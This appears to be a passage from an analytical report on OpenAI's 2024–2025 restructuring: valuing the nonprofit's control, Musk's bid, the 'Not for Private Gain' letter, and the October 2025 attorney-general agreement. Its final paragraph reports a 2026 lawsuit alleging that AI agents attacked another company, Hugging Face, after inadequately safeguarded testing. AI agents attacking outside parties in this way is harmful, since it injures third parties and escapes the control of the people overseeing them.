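Someone who buys a whole company usually pays more than the market price of its shares, called a control premium, because the purchase brings the power to run it. Public Citizen put the normal premium at 20 to 30 percent of a company's value. Investors were then reportedly valuing OpenAI at $150 billion, so even the low end of that range made control worth at least $30 billion.

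This was meant as a price for the nonprofit's control, not for everything it owned. Weissman told Marketplace (2025) that he had started with control because the nonprofit clearly had it, while it was unclear whether the nonprofit had much of a share interest in the company. His September letter asked for a further payment for lifting the profit caps. He also thought the premium should be higher than normal, because control would pass from an owner that did not seek profit to owners who did. That is plausible, but there are hardly any comparable deals to check it against.

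The estimate also depends heavily on the date. The funding round that closed in October 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and by the end of March 2025 a new round had valued it at $300 billion. A 20 percent premium was worth $31.4 billion at the first valuation and $60 billion at the second, although the nonprofit's rights had not changed.

On 10 February 2025, Musk's group offered a much higher figure, $97.375 billion in cash, with a deadline of 10 May (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, had written to both attorneys general in January that he assumed they would provide for competitive bidding (Value the Markets, *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*). OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*). Toberoff replied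 that OpenAI's leaders were already putting control of the company up for sale, but to themselves (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

Fortune (2025) noted that, after the bid, OpenAI's leaders would struggle to justify paying the nonprofit less than $97 billion, though a nonprofit board, unlike a for-profit board, has no duty to take the best price. The petitioners went further and treated the bid as a minimum.

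There are two problems with using Musk's $97.4 billion bid to value the charity's assets. First, he may not have wanted to buy. Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI* (2025) reports that his lawyers told the court he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped its plan, and that many observers saw the bid as a way to raise the price of the restructuring. Second, it is unclear what he was bidding for. Mathews described the bid as an offer for OpenAI's operating assets, while Ghaffary and Metz described it as an offer for the nonprofit. The price would have been low for the entire business, which was valued at $157 billion, but high for the nonprofit's interests alone, with investors keeping their claims.

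The company valuations are also a flawed starting point. In October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion on the understanding that it would restructure, so their price already assumed that the nonprofit would give up some of the rights that the advisors had to value. Weissman made this point in September 2025, in Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. He proposed that the minimum payment for removing the caps be the difference between OpenAI's value with them and without them. This seems the right comparison in principle, but it would require estimating OpenAI's value under a structure that many investors had refused to fund.

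### The stake of October 2025

OpenAI said in September 2025 that the nonprofit would receive at least $100 billion in equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025). OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit held 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, when the deal closed in October. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

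| Amount | Date | What it covered | Share of OpenAI's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | September 2024 | Control only | 20% of $150 billion; 19% of $157 billion; 10% of $300 billion |
| $97.4 billion | February 2025 | Musk's purchase, including control | 62% of $157 billion; 32% of $300 billion |
| About $130 billion | October 2025 | Shares received, with control kept | 26% of $500 billion |

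The final stake is the largest in dollars, but it's a smaller share of the company than Musk's bid was at either earlier valuation. Neither comparison shows whether the nonprofit got a fair price, because Musk wanted control and the nonprofit kept it. Comparing the $130 billion stake with Public Citizen's $30 billion figure doesn't show that the stake was generous either. Because the nonprofit kept control, OpenAI was paying for its profit rights, which Public Citizen had left out.

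The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and so gave up far more than it received. Whether that is right depends mostly on how likely OpenAI is to be enormously successful. The nonprofit used to be entitled to little until investors reached their caps, and to everything after that. It now shares in OpenAI's growth from the first dollar, in proportion to its stake.

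Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the caps add up to $300 billion and OpenAI will pay out either $300 billion or $3 trillion. The old residual stake would pay nothing in the first case and $2.7 trillion in the second. A 26 percent stake would pay $78 billion or $780 billion. If the chance of the larger payout is 10 percent, the old stake is worth $270 billion on average and the new one about $148 billion. If the chance is 1 percent, the old stake is worth $27 billion and the new one about $85 billion. In this example, the nonprofit gains from trading the old stake for the new one if the chance of the larger payout is below roughly 4 percent.

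The real caps and odds are different, and the example ignores the nonprofit's capped stake and any dilution by later investors. It also leaves out a warrant that gives the nonprofit more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant gives back some of what the nonprofit lost in the best case, but OpenAI has said only that the extra equity would be "significant". The critics' best evidence is OpenAI's own 2019 prediction that success would produce orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors. Anyone who believed that should have wanted a very high price for the residual stake.

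The shares went to the existing nonprofit, although the petitioners and Public Citizen had wanted them to go to independent charities. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on making society resilient to AI. The work on AI resilience fits the nonprofit's purpose more obviously than curing diseases does. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit "holds charitable assets in California" and that the nonprofit's board must ensure it carries out its charitable purpose.

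The same agreement contains no figure for the value of those assets. Bonta's office relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. This is a looser standard than the full fair market value the petitioners had demanded, because a price can be reasonable without being the highest the nonprofit could have obtained. The office also said it relied solely on information and representations from OpenAI and its advisors. The Delaware Department of Justice said the state hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, but its announcement gives no valuation, and Bonta's office has not published one.

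## Whether the charity could give up control

A fair price would not have settled whether the nonprofit could give up the business. Suppose a charity founded to run a museum sells its building and collection to a property company at full market value, then spends the money on hospitals. The hospitals may do more good than the museum did, but the charity no longer runs a museum, which was its purpose, and the people who donated paintings did not intend to fund hospitals.

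The museum's trustees could spend the money on another museum, but OpenAI's critics thought the nonprofit was unlikely to receive enough to buy back control of a leading AI developer.

### The letter of 17 April 2025

In the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), former OpenAI employees, law professors, AI researchers and nonprofits made this argument to Bonta and Jennings. Ten signatories had worked at OpenAI, and three had won Nobel Prizes: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. "Ultimately, I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created," Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, said in the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*.

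The signatories started from the nonprofit's stated purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. They quoted Brockman's 2019 statement that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". They also cited OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, which promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A company that existed only to build AGI, or to profit from it, would have little reason to promise that.

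If the charity's purpose concerns how AGI turns out, the nonprofit's most useful asset was its power over how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The December plan would have exchanged that power for shares and a grant-making role. The signatories compared this to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The comparison assumes that AGI is close and dangerous, which many people doubt. But OpenAI could not easily object, because Altman had recently said that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term" and had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

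The signatories relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A deal that poses "a clear threat to the charitable purpose" does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors approve it. By using a Delaware case, the signatories avoided the dispute over whether California law governs the nonprofit, but they still had to show that this deal posed such a threat.

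The signatories also argued that the plan would make the mission harder to enforce. The attorneys general could sue the nonprofit's directors for letting the company betray the mission, but under the December plan, the people running the company would have owed the public no duty that either office could enforce. Only shareholders could have sued, and the signatories expected them to favor profit. This slightly overstates the problem, because the nonprofit would itself have been a large shareholder and could presumably have sued too. But it could have enforced only a duty to balance the mission against other interests, which a board can satisfy quite easily.

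### OpenAI's case for letting go

OpenAI mainly argued that a developer without enough money cannot serve the mission. Its Charter says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and staying there had become very expensive. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. In 2025, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and Google $75 billion. If companies like these built AGI first, the nonprofit might fully control a company that no longer mattered. A charity may have good reason to hand over something it can't afford to maintain to someone who can.

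OpenAI also said the PBC would have "the exact same mission" as before. The company would then keep that mission even if the charity no longer ran it.

The signatories answered that the first argument holds only if humanity is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI before its rivals. They said the nonprofit's control, which the plan would remove, was the main thing that distinguished OpenAI from those rivals. They also questioned OpenAI's safety record, citing reports that it had rushed tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team. They added that if the aim was for an American company to beat a Chinese one, OpenAI could help another American company.

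OpenAI's only public reason for removing the nonprofit's control was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The signatories replied convincingly that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so helped the mission, and that the structure only stopped it from putting investors ahead of the mission. In May 2023, Altman had told Congress that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. The signatories asked what had changed in the 16 months before OpenAI's plans to restructure emerged, and OpenAI gave no public answer.

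### Delaware's review

Jennings, who represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under Delaware law, had been examining the question of control for six months when the letter arrived. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to turn the nonprofit itself into a PBC. In December 2024 she filed a brief about the review in Musk's federal lawsuit.

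Jennings's office hired outside lawyers and a bank, and coordinated with Bonta's. She aimed to keep the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control of the PBC, and make sure the deal treated the nonprofit fairly. Two of these aims concern control. Jennings listed them only when the review ended, so she may have described her early priorities in light of what she had won. Still, Delaware has published more about its priorities than California has. Delaware was also the natural state to lead on control under the internal affairs doctrine.

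### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI (2025) announced the revised plan on 5 May, 18 days after the open letter. The nonprofit would keep control, but the profit caps would still be removed. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company.

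Both attorneys general's offices very probably played a large part in the decision. OpenAI credited them along with civic leaders, and Jennings credited them too. Both accounts are somewhat self-serving, since OpenAI still needed the attorneys general not to sue and Jennings was announcing a success. But the offices, unlike OpenAI's other critics, could sue on behalf of the whole charity.

Musk was also adding to the pressure for the nonprofit to keep control. His lawsuit was heading for trial, and his bid had put a price on control, which was awkward while the nonprofit planned to give it up. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help fend off a hostile takeover. OpenAI was therefore considering a form of nonprofit control two months before the petition and the open letter, for reasons that may have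 had more to do with Musk than with charity law. The public campaigns probably did not give OpenAI the idea, but they may have made it harder to reject.

OpenAI also gave up less in the change than the headlines suggested. Altman said the compromise was good enough for investors that "they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. SoftBank, a major investor, could have taken back $10 billion if the restructuring had failed. SoftBank's finance chief said that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed", according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* in the newsletter Obsolete.

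With most of California's exchanges with OpenAI still unpublished, it isn't possible to say which pressure decided the matter.

### Two kinds of control

Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, described the revised plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure. In a follow-up letter of 12 May, Not for Private Gain (2025) disagreed. The nonprofit had managed the for-profit arm directly, under an operating agreement that put the mission ahead of profit. Under the revised plan, it would be a shareholder that chose the directors and left them to run the company.

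Those directors would have a legal duty to balance profit against the mission, no matter who appointed them. If they decided the duty required them to favor profit, the nonprofit could fire them, but their replacements would have the same duty and might reach the same decision. The attorneys general would lose influence too, because they supervise the nonprofit and could not make it use powers it didn't have. The group added that it knew of no reported case of anyone enforcing a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

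The group therefore asked Bonta and Jennings to require a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission first. It also wanted them to give the nonprofit stronger powers over the PBC or create some other way to enforce the clause.

### What the October 2025 agreement changed

The attorneys general obtained part of this. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On all other issues, they still balance the mission against those interests.

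The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee effectively has the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, initially the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's.

The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to:

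- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a change to the PBC's charter that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The agreement does not require the nonprofit to keep control forever. Its control depends on a special class of shares, and the agreement leaves the decision to give them up, "if ever", to the nonprofit's board. The board would have to notify the attorney general beforehand. The attorney general could not veto the decision but could go to court.

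The office relied on OpenAI's representations, which matters for the safety committee because its powers come partly from a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by the organizers of the April letter, calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. The table draws on the statement's comparison.

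| | Before | December plan | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Direct management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety decisions |
| Most directors must be independent | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, through the Charter |
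| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The organizers' most serious doubt was that the same directors, apart from Kolter, sat on both boards. The agreement requires that, within a year, one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board, and that those who serve on both take annual training on their duties. But if most of the shared directors are loyal first to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to fire PBC directors means little, because they would have to fire themselves.

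The organizers were also concerned that other shareholders can remove up to a third of the PBC's board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. This seems less worrying for now, because if the nonprofit voted its 26 percent stake against a removal, holders of roughly nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for it.

They regretted that the mission does not explicitly come first in areas such as lobbying, where it might also conflict with profit. They regretted the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI even more. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had previously excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to sell AGI. They also worried that the warrant for extra shares, which depends on a steep rise in the PBC's share price, might tempt the nonprofit to favor speed when its safety committee should be cautious.

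The organizers thought the attorneys general might do more oversight than before, even though the nonprofit now controls less. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

These terms did not satisfy everyone. As OpenAI prepared to go public, a coalition asked Bonta to check whether the nonprofit was following the agreement and whether its governance protected it from conflicts of interest, according to the advocacy group Economic Security Project.

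In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC, alleging that OpenAI had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards before AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. He brought the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* under unfair competition and public nuisance law, not under charity law or the October 2025 agreement.
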